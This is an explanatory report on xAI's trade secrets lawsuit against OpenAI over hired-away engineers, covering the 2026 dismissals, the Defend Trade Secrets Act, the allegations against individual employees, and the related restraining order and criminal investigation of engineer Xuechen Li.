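# The dismissal of xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI

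## The ruling, the parties and the law behind the case

On 24 February 2026 Rita F. Lin, a US district judge in San Francisco, dismissed a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, accused its competitor OpenAI of taking its trade secrets by hiring away its staff. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The main example here was xAI's source code. xAI pointed to eight former employees whom OpenAI had recruited at around the same time, and accused two of them of copying source code to personal devices before they left. Lin objected that xAI's allegations were largely about these former employees and included almost nothing about OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote in the 15-page order, which the Daily Journal quoted in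 *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).

Lin gave xAI leave to amend, which is permission to file a corrected complaint after a dismissal, and set a deadline of 17 March. As the trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026), xAI could use the new complaint only to fix the faults Lin had identified, and needed her permission to add claims or parties. xAI filed again in March, and Lin dismissed that version in June without a further chance to amend, which left an appeal as xAI's remaining way to revive the suit. xAI appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal courts in California, and filed its opening brief there in August.

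### The parties and the judge

xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own). The company changed hands and name while the case was going on. Musk folded it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. The lawsuit still carries the old name, *X.AI Corp. v. OpenAI, Inc.*

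Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as Brittain notes in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, and later fell out with its leadership. In May 2026 he lost a separate suit over OpenAI's turn from its nonprofit mission to a for-profit structure, when a jury in Oakland found that he had filed too late, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers opened their *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) by calling the trade secrets case "yet another front in Elon Musk's campaign" against the company. That may be a fair reading of the motive, but the motive has no bearing on whether xAI's complaint was legally adequate.

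The only defendants are three OpenAI companies. None of the eight former employees is a party, though xAI had sued one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, in a separate action a month earlier. Lin wrote that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees". Much of the difficulty in the case comes from the difference between a claim against an engineer and a claim against the company that offered that engineer a job.

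Lin, a Biden appointee, sits in the Northern District of California, the federal trial court for San Francisco and Silicon Valley. Disputes over departing engineers are common there, and she had handled another, *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, a few months earlier. OpenAI's lawyers cited her July 2025 decision in that case throughout their motion.

### The Defend Trade Secrets Act

xAI's main claim rested on the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the US federal law under which the owner of a trade secret can sue whoever misappropriates it. Congress created this right in May 2016 by adding it to an older section of federal law that had provided only for civil suits by the Attorney General. The owner can sue if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section (18 U.S.C. § 1836). A company that offers a chatbot across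 the whole country has no trouble meeting that condition.

According to OpenAI's motion, a plaintiff must allege that it owns a valid trade secret, that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret, and that the defendant misappropriated it. This list closely follows the statute, though it comes from a party's brief. OpenAI mainly contested misappropriation and said little in the motion about whether Grok's source code was valuable or whether xAI had guarded it properly.

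Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, including formulas, processes, programs and code, however it is stored, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the definition referred to the public instead of other people who could profit. The change can matter in AI, because a training technique that every large laboratory knows would not qualify, even if the public has never heard of it.

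Misappropriation, in § 1839(5), takes one of two forms:

- Acquisition: a person acquires another's trade secret and knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means.
- Disclosure or use: a person discloses or uses another's trade secret without consent, and also meets one of several conditions about how they came by it. They may have used improper means themselves. They may have known, or had reason to know, that it came from someone who used improper means or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy, or that they had acquired it in circumstances that put them under such a duty themselves. A further branch covers people who learn that they hold a trade secret by accident or mistake before they have materially changed their position.

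Section 1839(6) defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy". It excludes reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by taking it apart), independent derivation and any other lawful way of getting the information. The law therefore treats inducement, meaning encouraging or directing another person to take or disclose a trade secret, as a form of improper means. The definition of misappropriation does not include merely possessing a trade secret, and nearly all of it requires that the defendant knew or had reason to know of the wrongdoing. A company that receives a stolen file with no reason to suspect its origin has not, at that point, misappropriated anything.

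Suppose an engineer at company A breaches her contract by copying a confidential file to her own laptop a week before she starts at company B. She may well have misappropriated a trade secret already, since breaching a duty of secrecy is an improper means. On these facts alone, company B has done nothing. If B's recruiter told her to bring the file, B induced the breach. If she sends the file to her new manager, and the manager can see where it came from, B has acquired it with the knowledge the law requires. But if she shows it to nobody and uses it in her work at B, the use is hers, and company A needs another rule to hold B responsible. That rule is vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their work. Section 1839 doesn't mention it, so courts apply it from the general law on employers.

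xAI tried all of these routes to OpenAI, and Lin found that it had not alleged enough for any of them. She also dismissed a companion claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, because xAI had rested it on the same allegations of misappropriation. OpenAI had offered a broader argument against the state-law claims in xAI's original complaint: California's own trade secrets statute, it said, displaces any other state claim that depends on the taking of a trade secret, even when the plaintiff has not sued under that statute.

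A plaintiff that wins under the DTSA can recover its actual loss, plus any unjust gain to the defendant that the loss does not already account for. A court can instead order the defendant to pay a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. It can also issue an injunction, but not one that prevents a person from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The court can make a plaintiff that brought its claim in bad faith pay the defendant's legal fees.

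### Motions to dismiss and the plausibility standard

A federal lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and the legal claims based on them. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the complaint, even if true, does not make out a legal claim. OpenAI filed one under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If the judge denies the motion, the case normally proceeds to discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and then perhaps to trial. If the judge grants it, the case may end before the plaintiff can obtain any of the defendant's internal documents.

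The Supreme Court set the test for motions to dismiss in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), both of which OpenAI quoted. Under this test, called the plausibility standard, a complaint must contain enough facts to state a claim that is "plausible on its face". The judge accepts those facts as true, but they must let the court infer "more than the mere possibility of misconduct". Plausible is a lower bar than probable, so a plaintiff does not have to show that its story is the most likely one.

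The judge sets aside statements that are only legal conclusions, then asks what the remaining facts suggest, drawing reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. One such conclusion in xAI's original complaint was the allegation, made "on information and belief", that OpenAI had acquired the trade secrets through improper means. Lawyers use that phrase for things their client suspects but cannot vouch for directly. OpenAI objected that the allegation merely repeated the words of the statute. The judge does have to accept factual allegations, such as a dated message from a recruiter or a record of an engineer uploading code to a cloud account.

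Eight people might move from xAI to OpenAI within a few months because OpenAI was running a scheme to collect secrets, or because it was offering better jobs. Since the moves fit both explanations equally well, they leave a scheme possible, but xAI needs something more to make it plausible.

The best evidence of what OpenAI's recruiters and managers intended would be inside OpenAI, and xAI could demand it only after surviving the motion to dismiss. xAI's lawyers made this point at the hearing, but Lin did not accept it as a reason to let the case proceed.

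A judge who grants a motion to dismiss also decides whether to give the plaintiff leave to amend, which is permission to file a new complaint. If the judge refuses, the case is over in that court and the plaintiff can only appeal. This is called a dismissal "with prejudice", and it means the plaintiff cannot bring the same claim again. Lin dismissed xAI's case with prejudice in June, when she concluded that going on would be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

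The ruling does not establish what happened in the summer of 2025. Lin took xAI's factual allegations as true because the procedure required it, and she made no finding that they were true. xAI alleged that Li gave OpenAI an interview presentation containing confidential information, and OpenAI replied that the presentation never took place. A court cannot weigh that denial on a motion to dismiss, so OpenAI also had to argue that the allegation would fail even if it were accurate, and Lin did not need to decide whether the presentation happened. Her remark that xAI might have claims against a couple of the engineers also rests on allegations, as does everything in the order about downloaded code.

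Lin concluded that xAI had not sufficiently described what OpenAI was supposed to have done. The Daily Journal wrote that, in her view, xAI "couldn't provide evidence" of misuse by OpenAI, but the case had not reached the stage at which either side has to provide evidence. Her conclusion is narrower than a finding that OpenAI did nothing wrong, though it has the same practical effect if the dismissal stands.

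### Chronology

Lin ruled in February on xAI's first amended complaint, which xAI had filed in October 2025 to replace the original. The March 2026 version is the second amended complaint.

- August 2025: xAI sued Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets about Grok to take with him to OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).
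- 24 September 2025: xAI sued OpenAI, a date that Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) confirms. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) gives 3 February 2026 instead, which is wrong; that was the day of the hearing.
- 2 October 2025: OpenAI moved to dismiss the original complaint. xAI filed the first amended complaint later that month.
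- 30 January 2026: Lin told both sides that she was inclined to grant OpenAI's motion "in full", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).
- 3 February 2026: Lin heard argument on the motion.
- 24 February 2026: Lin dismissed the first amended complaint with leave to amend.
- 9 March 2026: Lin refused xAI's request to pause the case for six months while it investigated. xAI should have done enough investigating before it sued, she said, as Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).
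- March 2026: xAI filed the second amended complaint.
- 15 June 2026: Lin dismissed it without leave to amend.
- 13 July 2026: xAI gave notice of its appeal. On the same day OpenAI asked Lin to award it more than $1 million in attorney fees on the ground that xAI had sued in bad faith, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).
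- August 2026: xAI filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit, arguing that Lin had misapplied the DTSA. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) carried the news on 24 August.

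## What xAI said eight former employees did

In its September 2025 complaint, xAI said the departures resulted from a plan by OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI felt threatened by Grok and was picking out people who knew xAI's source code or its methods for launching data centers, then getting them to break their duties of confidentiality. xAI called this a "strategic campaign", according to Courthouse News Service's *Elon Musk's xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025). Most of the detail concerned three people: the engineers Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, and a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. The other five were Uday Ruddarraju, Sreekanth Pothanis, Mike Dalton, Hieu Pham and Ethan Knight.

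On 2 October 2025, OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss and an answer (OpenAI, 2025). In an answer, the defendant responds to each numbered paragraph of the complaint by admitting the allegation, denying it, or stating that it does not know enough to judge, which counts as a denial. OpenAI admitted most of the dates on which it had recruited people, but denied encouraging any theft or receiving anything stolen. It mostly said that it did not know what the engineers had done with xAI's files while they still worked at xAI. The answer gives OpenAI's position, which no court has tested.

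OpenAI also explained the departures by saying that people were leaving xAI anyway. In the preceding months xAI had lost its general counsel, another senior lawyer, a founder who had led its engineering teams and the chief executive of its subsidiary X, and none of them had gone to OpenAI. xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI added that it requires new hires to agree not to bring in a previous employer's confidential information or use it in their work.

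### Xuechen Li

*Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (Belanger, 2026) describes Li as one of xAI's earliest engineers. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an essay by Tishler for her law firm, Beck Reed Riden, recounts that xAI accused Li of taking its entire source code base. xAI's case for OpenAI's involvement depended heavily on timing. Tifa Chen, an OpenAI recruiter, was in touch with Li on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, during the same days in July 2025 that Li allegedly took the code.

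| Date in 2025 | What xAI alleged | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Li gave OpenAI an interview presentation containing confidential information | Denied; no such presentation took place |
| 24 July | Chen told Li on Signal about a link, which xAI believed led to cloud storage | The link led to a folder of recruiting documents |
| 25 July | Li uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account, from which he copied it to his own laptop | No knowledge of what Li did |
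| 28 July | OpenAI offered Li a job | Admitted |
| By 1 August | Li accepted | Admitted |

Li never started the job. OpenAI withdrew the offer after xAI sued Li separately and won a temporary restraining order that barred the move.

In xAI's account, Li got the offer because of the source code. xAI alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with the presentation and "strung Li along" for more than a week, offering a job only after Li took the code. OpenAI's lawyers got this order wrong in both of their filings, where they described xAI as alleging that Li downloaded the code after accepting an offer. According to the dates in their own answer, the upload came three days before the offer. The error was probably a slip, because OpenAI gives the order correctly elsewhere in the motion. But the order matters, because it is much easier to argue that Li got the job in exchange for the code if the upload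 came first.

The link is less helpful to xAI. OpenAI says Chen sent Li a folder of standard benefits and pay material, then a few days later sent an updated link that included the offer itself. Li opened the folder on 24 July and did not have permission to upload to it. According to OpenAI, Li never put source code there or in any of the company's other folders, and could not have done so. OpenAI reproduced Chen's recruiting emails and the folder's contents in its answer, and accused xAI, which had access to Li's email, of knowing all along that the link was harmless. This is the best supported of OpenAI's denials. It also fits xAI's own version of events, in which the code went to Li's personal account.

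xAI had two further details to offer about that upload. Li had connected the personal cloud account to ChatGPT, as Belanger reports from Lin's ruling. And about four hours after Li downloaded the code, an OpenAI recruiter sent Li a message on Signal reading "nw!". xAI took this to mean "no way!" and to show the recruiter's excitement at getting hold of the code. OpenAI insists it meant "no worries". Two letters are slender evidence either way, and their meaning depends on what Li had written just before. OpenAI said in its answer that Chen had not known about any download. Lin dealt with the dispute in a footnote, and she concluded that even on xAI's reading nothing showed that the recruiter or OpenAI had asked for the files or opened them.

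xAI also alleged that Li tried to cover up the download, including by visiting websites about file recovery, and that Li later confessed to taking the code. OpenAI's position is that it had no part in any of this. It says it never asked Li to download the code, and that Li neither sent it the code nor mentioned having it.

Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* says that xAI's first amended complaint accused Li of putting the source code in personal iCloud and GitHub accounts and then opening those accounts from OpenAI's own network. OpenAI supposedly learned of this during Li's "onboarding" and did nothing. That is hard to reconcile with Li never having worked there, though the word might refer to paperwork between the acceptance and the withdrawal of the offer. The allegation would be very damaging to OpenAI, because a login from its network would be the closest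 thing in the case to a connection between the stolen code and the company. But neither Belanger nor Courthouse News mentions such a login in reporting Lin's ruling, so there is good reason to doubt that xAI alleged it in quite that form.

### Jimmy Fraiture

Chen also recruited Fraiture at almost the same time. OpenAI admitted that Chen had sent Fraiture a calendar invitation by 17 July and that the two sometimes discussed recruiting on Signal. Fraiture arranged a visit to OpenAI for 24 July, the same day as the message to Li about the link, and signed an OpenAI nondisclosure agreement, which the company called a standard part of interviewing. OpenAI made an offer on 29 July, and Fraiture accepted by 30 July.

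xAI alleged that Fraiture started copying the next day. On 31 July, by its account, Fraiture used AirDrop, Apple's feature for sending files wirelessly between nearby devices, to move source code and other confidential material from an xAI laptop to a personal device. The files included a recording of a company meeting at which Musk discussed future plans, the product roadmap and commercial contracts, as Courthouse News Service reported. xAI also alleged that Fraiture was not forthcoming when it asked what had been downloaded.

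xAI alleged that Fraiture kept the code "for at least a few weeks" and deleted it while on garden leave, when a departing employee is still employed but does no work. Fraiture has also said that the deletion came before the new job, according to Belanger. OpenAI admitted that the job began on 2 September 2025, and its lawyers argued that Fraiture could hardly have used code there that had already been deleted. xAI did not allege that Fraiture still had any of the files after that date.

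Fraiture's case also differs from Li's in the order of events. He had already accepted the job when the copying allegedly began, so the theory that OpenAI held back an offer until it saw code does not fit. Bloomberg Law reported xAI's broader theory that OpenAI used large pay packages to entice both engineers to steal the code as they left. OpenAI replied that AI researchers are expensive everywhere, and that xAI itself had offered each of them "millions of dollars" in cash and equity.

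OpenAI said it had no knowledge of the AirDrop copying. It denied encouraging Fraiture to take anything or receiving any xAI code. It admitted that Fraiture visited its San Francisco office on joining and that Chen, the recruiter, is based there. In the amended complaint, xAI added that within weeks of leaving, Fraiture had joined an OpenAI team working on similar technology, according to Beck Reed Riden. The code at issue was for xAI's infrastructure and its inference clusters, the groups of computers that run a finished model to answer users' questions.

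### The senior finance executive

The executive spent three months at xAI. xAI's complaint concerned knowledge of how it builds data centers and brings them into service so fast. The company alleged that the executive regarded its data center operations as its "secret sauce" and took that knowledge to OpenAI, for what xAI called a "data center-focused position". Belanger reports that xAI described this as a "lesser role" and alleged that the executive had no experience with AI data centers before joining.

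OpenAI's lawyers objected that, in the words xAI itself quoted, the executive had used "secret sauce" to describe xAI's data center *team*. The correction is fair, and it matters because a company cannot own its staff as a trade secret.

xAI's other evidence was about how the executive left. The executive declined to sign a termination certificate, a document in which a departing employee confirms having returned or deleted the company's confidential material. When xAI wrote to raise its concerns and ask how the new job overlapped with the old one, the executive sent back an obscene refusal. xAI inferred that the executive "simply did not care" about protecting its secrets. OpenAI said xAI had taken one email out of context. Rudeness to a former employer is weak evidence of theft in any case, and OpenAI offered a reason for the bad feeling.

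According to OpenAI, the executive quit over unlawful activity at xAI and had described it in a demand for arbitration (a private alternative to a lawsuit). OpenAI also says the executive never received the information or the control over the company's finances that the job required. These accusations come from xAI's opponent in a lawsuit and need the same caution as xAI's own. OpenAI's account of the timing responds more directly to the allegation that the executive resigned "as part of a corrupt bargain" to exploit xAI's confidential information for OpenAI. OpenAI says it had no contact with the executive until several weeks after the resignation. If that is right, the executive could not have made such a bargain with OpenAI before resigning.

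It is less clear what, if anything, xAI accused the executive of taking. OpenAI's lawyers argued that xAI had originally alleged only that the executive had access to secrets, not that the executive downloaded, kept or disclosed any. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI alleged in the amended complaint that the executive "carried" its confidential data center expansion plan to OpenAI and took on a role buying GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) and building facilities. But Lin, ruling on the amended complaint, wrote that xAI alleged only that the executive "merely possessed xAI trade secrets about data centers". Perhaps xAI meant that the executive carried the plan in memory.

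### The other five

xAI's original complaint named Ruddarraju, Pothanis, Dalton, Pham and Knight and described their responsibilities at xAI. According to OpenAI's motion, it accused them of nothing beyond taking jobs at OpenAI. OpenAI admitted hiring all five. Its lawyers asked the judge to strike the passage about them if she did not dismiss the whole case, on the ground that xAI was publicly maligning people it had not accused of any wrongdoing.

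xAI had more to allege by the time Lin ruled in February. Two former employees had kept xAI work chats on their personal devices after leaving, and had later shared that information with a third party whom xAI did not identify. A third had tried to open an internal xAI document about data center optimization after starting at OpenAI, and had failed. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* adds that this person was also after hiring information. The remaining two, in Lin's words, "simply left xAI for OpenAI". Together with Li, Fraiture and the finance executive, that makes eight.

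Courthouse News and Engadget do not name the people accused of these acts, so it would be a mistake to link any of the five to the chats or the failed login. At least two of the five face no accusation.

Even the leftover chats may be a normal result of working at xAI, if OpenAI's account is correct. In its October answer, before xAI amended its complaint, OpenAI said that xAI has its employees use personal messaging apps on their own phones for work. It said xAI had sometimes kept sending company information to people's devices after they had left the company and tried to leave the channels. This would not explain someone passing the information to a third party, though xAI did not allege that the third party was OpenAI.

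The failed login is odder because it is the only act in this group that xAI said happened after the person had started work at OpenAI. It suggests an interest in xAI's data center methods, but the person never got the document.

### The secrets xAI claimed and how it guarded them

The two companies disagree about how open xAI was before it sued. OpenAI says its lawyers repeatedly asked xAI's lawyers for specifics about the missing information so they could look for it, but got no reply. Musk wrote on X that xAI had sent OpenAI "many warning letters". Both could be true, since warning letters don't have to include those specifics.

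xAI referred to its secrets in fairly general terms in the original complaint, mostly as code and infrastructure. The amended complaint ran to 34 pages with several exhibits, and in it xAI set out four categories, as Beck Reed Riden summarizes them:

- The source code and architecture of Grok. This covered the methods for training and fine-tuning the model (adjusting it after its main training), for tokenization (splitting text into the units a model processes) and for safety tuning.
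- The design of the infrastructure and inference clusters, including how xAI scales them up and divides work among its GPUs.
- Methods for building data centers, down to the cabling, power distribution and cooling.
- Business information: product roadmaps, internal performance figures, suppliers and their prices, and plans for future research.

xAI's list of claimed trade secrets matches the individual accusations reasonably well. Li and Fraiture allegedly took code, the executive knew about data centers, and the meeting recording would fall under business information. But the list is very broad. It includes areas that every large AI developer has to work on, such as tokenization and cooling, and xAI would eventually have to show which of its methods its competitors did not already know.

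To show that it protected its secrets, xAI attached confidentiality and invention assignment agreements that its employees had signed. It said it limited access to Grok's code and data center specifications to a small group, required multi-factor authentication for cloud storage, restricted transfers out of its systems and watched for unusual downloads. It also required departing staff to sign the termination certificate that the finance executive refused to sign. xAI alleged that Li signed one but broke it almost immediately.

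OpenAI denied that xAI's practices met the industry standard, and pointed to the use of personal phones. There is also some tension in xAI's own account, since an engineer was allegedly able to upload the entire code base to a personal account despite the download monitoring. But the law requires only reasonable measures, and measures can be reasonable even if someone gets past them. OpenAI did not pursue the point in its motion.

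### What changed in the amended complaint

xAI sued in September on three legal grounds. The first was the DTSA, the second was intentional interference with prospective economic advantage, a state-law claim for wrongfully disrupting a relationship from which the plaintiff expected to benefit, and the third was California's Unfair Competition Law. The wrongful act that xAI alleged for the interference claim was itself a violation of the DTSA, so that claim added little of its own. xAI seems to have dropped it when it amended. Mealey's' *Judge Dismisses xAI's Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the amended complaint as resting on the DTSA and the Unfair Competition Law, and those are the only two claims on which Lin is reported to have ruled.

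On 28 October Lin confirmed that xAI's amended complaint had made OpenAI's pending motion moot, so OpenAI had to file a new one. xAI attached the restraining order against Li as an exhibit to the complaint, to show that a court had already taken its accusations against at least one engineer seriously.

In the autumn of 2025, Tishler wrote that xAI's amended complaint included the "key factual allegation missing from the first version", that OpenAI had used the secrets. By her summary, xAI alleged that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its model-training infrastructure, which improved its efficiency and costs, and had used them to speed up work on its language models. Lin, however, found no "nonconclusory allegations that OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed, or used xAI's trade secrets". Tishler later agreed with Lin, writing of OpenAI in Beck Reed Riden's essay that there was "no allegation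 that it ever received or incorporated what was stolen".

Lin's use of "nonconclusory" may reconcile the two accounts. xAI may have asserted that OpenAI used its methods but given no supporting facts, such as which system or method was involved, or what changed and when. A judge has to disregard such an assertion. Tishler's early summary would then be right that the assertion was in the complaint, and her later description would be a loose way of saying it carried no weight. The early summary also differs from the ruling on the finance executive and is hard to reconcile with it on Li's supposed onboarding. Where the two conflict, Lin's description is the safer guide to what xAI had alleged, because she was ruling on the complaint itself.

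## xAI's separate lawsuit against Xuechen Li

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025, four weeks before it sued OpenAI, and both cases went to Lin. Li had earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). He helped to develop and train Grok, and his work gave him access to components from every part of xAI's technology.

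xAI paid Li partly in stock, and in June 2025 it arranged for him to sell some of it for more than $4.7 million. He then asked to sell more, and xAI arranged a second sale for $2.2 million, which it says it did because it wanted to keep him. Li received the proceeds on 23 and 25 July. xAI alleges that on 25 July he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage. He resigned three days later. The stock sales suggest that Li was preparing to leave, which he was free to do, but they are weak evidence of theft because anyone about to leave a private company has an obvious reason to sell first.

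xAI says that Li had accepted OpenAI's offer before he resigned, and that he was due to start on 19 August. OpenAI dates its offer to 28 July, the day of the resignation. For both to be right, Li must have received the offer, accepted it and resigned on a single day, unless he and OpenAI had reached an informal understanding earlier.

xAI's complaint was vague about what Li had taken, calling it "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT". Companies often hold back such details because court filings are public. By the first hearing, five days later, the accusation was that he had stolen the "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

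According to xAI, Li renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and system logs. On 1 August, his last day, he signed the termination certificate, stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them all. xAI says it relied on the certificate and let him leave without investigating. It discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after the upload, in a routine review of logs from security software meant to catch this kind of transfer.

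### The alleged admission

xAI sent Li a demand letter the same day. He hired a criminal defense lawyer, and the two of them met xAI at its lawyers' offices in Redwood City on 14 and 15 August. There, xAI says, Li admitted taking the files and covering his tracks, both aloud and in a handwritten statement. xAI called these facts "beyond dispute".

If xAI describes the statement accurately, Li will find it hard to explain away, since he made it with a lawyer present. But xAI only paraphrased it in the complaint, so its exact wording, which matters, is unknown. Li might also try to keep it out of evidence. xAI itself called the meetings "negotiations", and federal courts generally do not let one side use what the other said in settlement talks to prove a disputed claim.

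Accounts also differ on how much Li admitted. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) opens by reporting that Li admitted stealing the secrets to bring them to OpenAI. xAI claimed only that he admitted taking the files and hiding that he had done so, not that he had told it why he took them or whether anyone had asked him to. An admission on either point would have been very useful to xAI a month later, when it sued OpenAI.

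For a few more days Li appeared to cooperate. He let xAI hold two of his laptops and his phone but not open them. On 18 August he signed an authorization for xAI's forensic experts to copy and search his devices and accounts. He also agreed to supply his passwords and not change them until at least 15 September. xAI says it delayed suing because of this cooperation.

The authorization did not give xAI access to the account to which Li had allegedly uploaded the files. According to xAI, he had changed its password on 11 August, after receiving the demand letter, and did not include the new one in the credentials he supplied. His lawyers replied that he did not remember the new password. xAI also found several undisclosed accounts, some containing xAI material, and he reportedly did not remember those either. xAI sued Li ten days after he signed the authorization.

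### The restraining order

On 2 September Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short-term court order that holds a situation in place while a case begins. Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that she would issue one, but raised concerns about parts of it. Lin worked from xAI's own draft, which she modified, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). Within three business days, Li had to:

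- give up his personal devices, email and online storage for up to 14 days, so that forensic examiners could find and delete xAI's confidential information;
- return any of that information that he had on paper;
- list in writing every device, account and place where he had ever stored or opened it;
- supply his passwords and other credentials, and leave them unchanged during the examination;
- help xAI to reset or recover any password he said he had forgotten.

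Lin limited this to devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI. Li could buy a new phone and open new accounts if he moved nothing onto them from the old ones. He also had to answer xAI's written questions under oath within seven days and sit for a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) within ten. In the meantime, he could not use, share or destroy any of xAI's confidential information, and he could log into his old accounts only to help xAI recover access.

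The order also barred Li from any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information, so xAI largely controlled when the ban would end. Until then, he also could not communicate about generative AI with any employee, supplier or customer of a competitor, which, read literally, would include anyone who pays for ChatGPT.

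Lin's order respected the DTSA's limit on injunctions against taking a job, at least in form, because it restricted only the kind of work Li could do, and only until the files were gone. For an AI researcher, though, a ban on that work differs little from a ban on taking the job. The order is easier to defend because it depended on files and not on what Li remembered. California rejects inevitable disclosure, the theory that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Once xAI had confirmed the deletion, Li could have gone to work for OpenAI even if he still remembered much of xAI's code.

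Tishler wrote for Beck Reed Riden that Lin, in granting the order, had found xAI likely to win its trade secret claim. The order itself is less specific. Lin found that xAI's evidence established "the elements necessary" for a restraining order, and otherwise referred to the reasons she had given at the hearing. A likelihood of success is normally one of those elements, so Tishler's reading is reasonable. But courts in the Ninth Circuit can also grant such an order when the plaintiff raises serious questions on the merits and would suffer far more without the order than the defendant would with it. Lin also described xAI's motion as an attempt to stop Li from breaching his confidentiality agreement, so she may have granted the order on the contract claim instead. In any case, the finding was provisional. Lin made it five days into the case, after Li's lawyer had accepted that an order was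 coming.

OpenAI admitted revoking Li's offer but did not say when or why. Beck Reed Riden places the decision after the restraining order, by which time Li's planned start date had already passed. The revocation later hurt xAI's case against OpenAI because Li never started the job and so could not have used the code there.

### The FBI searches and the Fifth Amendment

According to Tishler's account of Li's court filings, FBI agents searched Li and his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. They seized three phones, several computers, a flash drive, notebooks, bank receipts and keys. Li also said in the filings that the authorities had told him he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation. To get a search warrant, agents have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. That standard is far lower than the one for a conviction, and Li had no chance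 to argue against the warrants beforehand.

The crime under investigation is theft of trade secrets, under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, which carries up to ten years in prison for each count. Prosecutors would have to prove that Li knowingly took a trade secret, that he meant it to benefit someone other than its owner, and that he knew the owner would be harmed. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or international commerce. Belanger's February 2026 article, excerpted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, says the FBI is trying to prove that Li meant to benefit OpenAI. Prosecutors do not need to prove that, because someone who takes code to advance his own career also means it to benefit someone other than the owner.

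Prison sentences in past trade secret cases have varied widely. Tishler mentions Klaus Pflugbeil, who received 24 months in 2024 after pleading guilty to conspiring to send an electric vehicle company's trade secrets. Xiaorong You received 14 years in 2022 for stealing formulas for coatings, though a jury had also convicted her of economic espionage and wire fraud.

The restraining order therefore put Li in a difficult position. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves in a criminal case, and they can also invoke it in a civil suit if a truthful answer might help prosecutors. It does not generally protect the contents of files they made or copied voluntarily, because nobody compelled them to create those files.

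Handing over files can also concede facts that prosecutors might otherwise have to prove. If a court orders a man to produce every device that holds his former employer's code and he produces a laptop, he concedes that the code exists, that it is on the laptop, that the laptop is his, and that he recognizes the code as his former employer's. The written list that Lin ordered from Li raised the problem even more directly, because Li would have been stating in his own words where the allegedly stolen data had been.

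Revealing a password can also incriminate a person, because knowing it is good evidence of controlling the account. Courts disagree about when they can compel someone to reveal one. Li's lawyers had already told xAI that he could not remember the password to the most important account, so supplying it would cast doubt on their statement as well as connect him to the account.

A court can order someone to hand over files when the authorities already know that the files exist and who has them, because handing them over then reveals nothing new. This rule might apply to Li, who, according to xAI, had already confessed to the copying. But it would not help xAI with copies or accounts that neither it nor the FBI knew about, and xAI most needed to find those.

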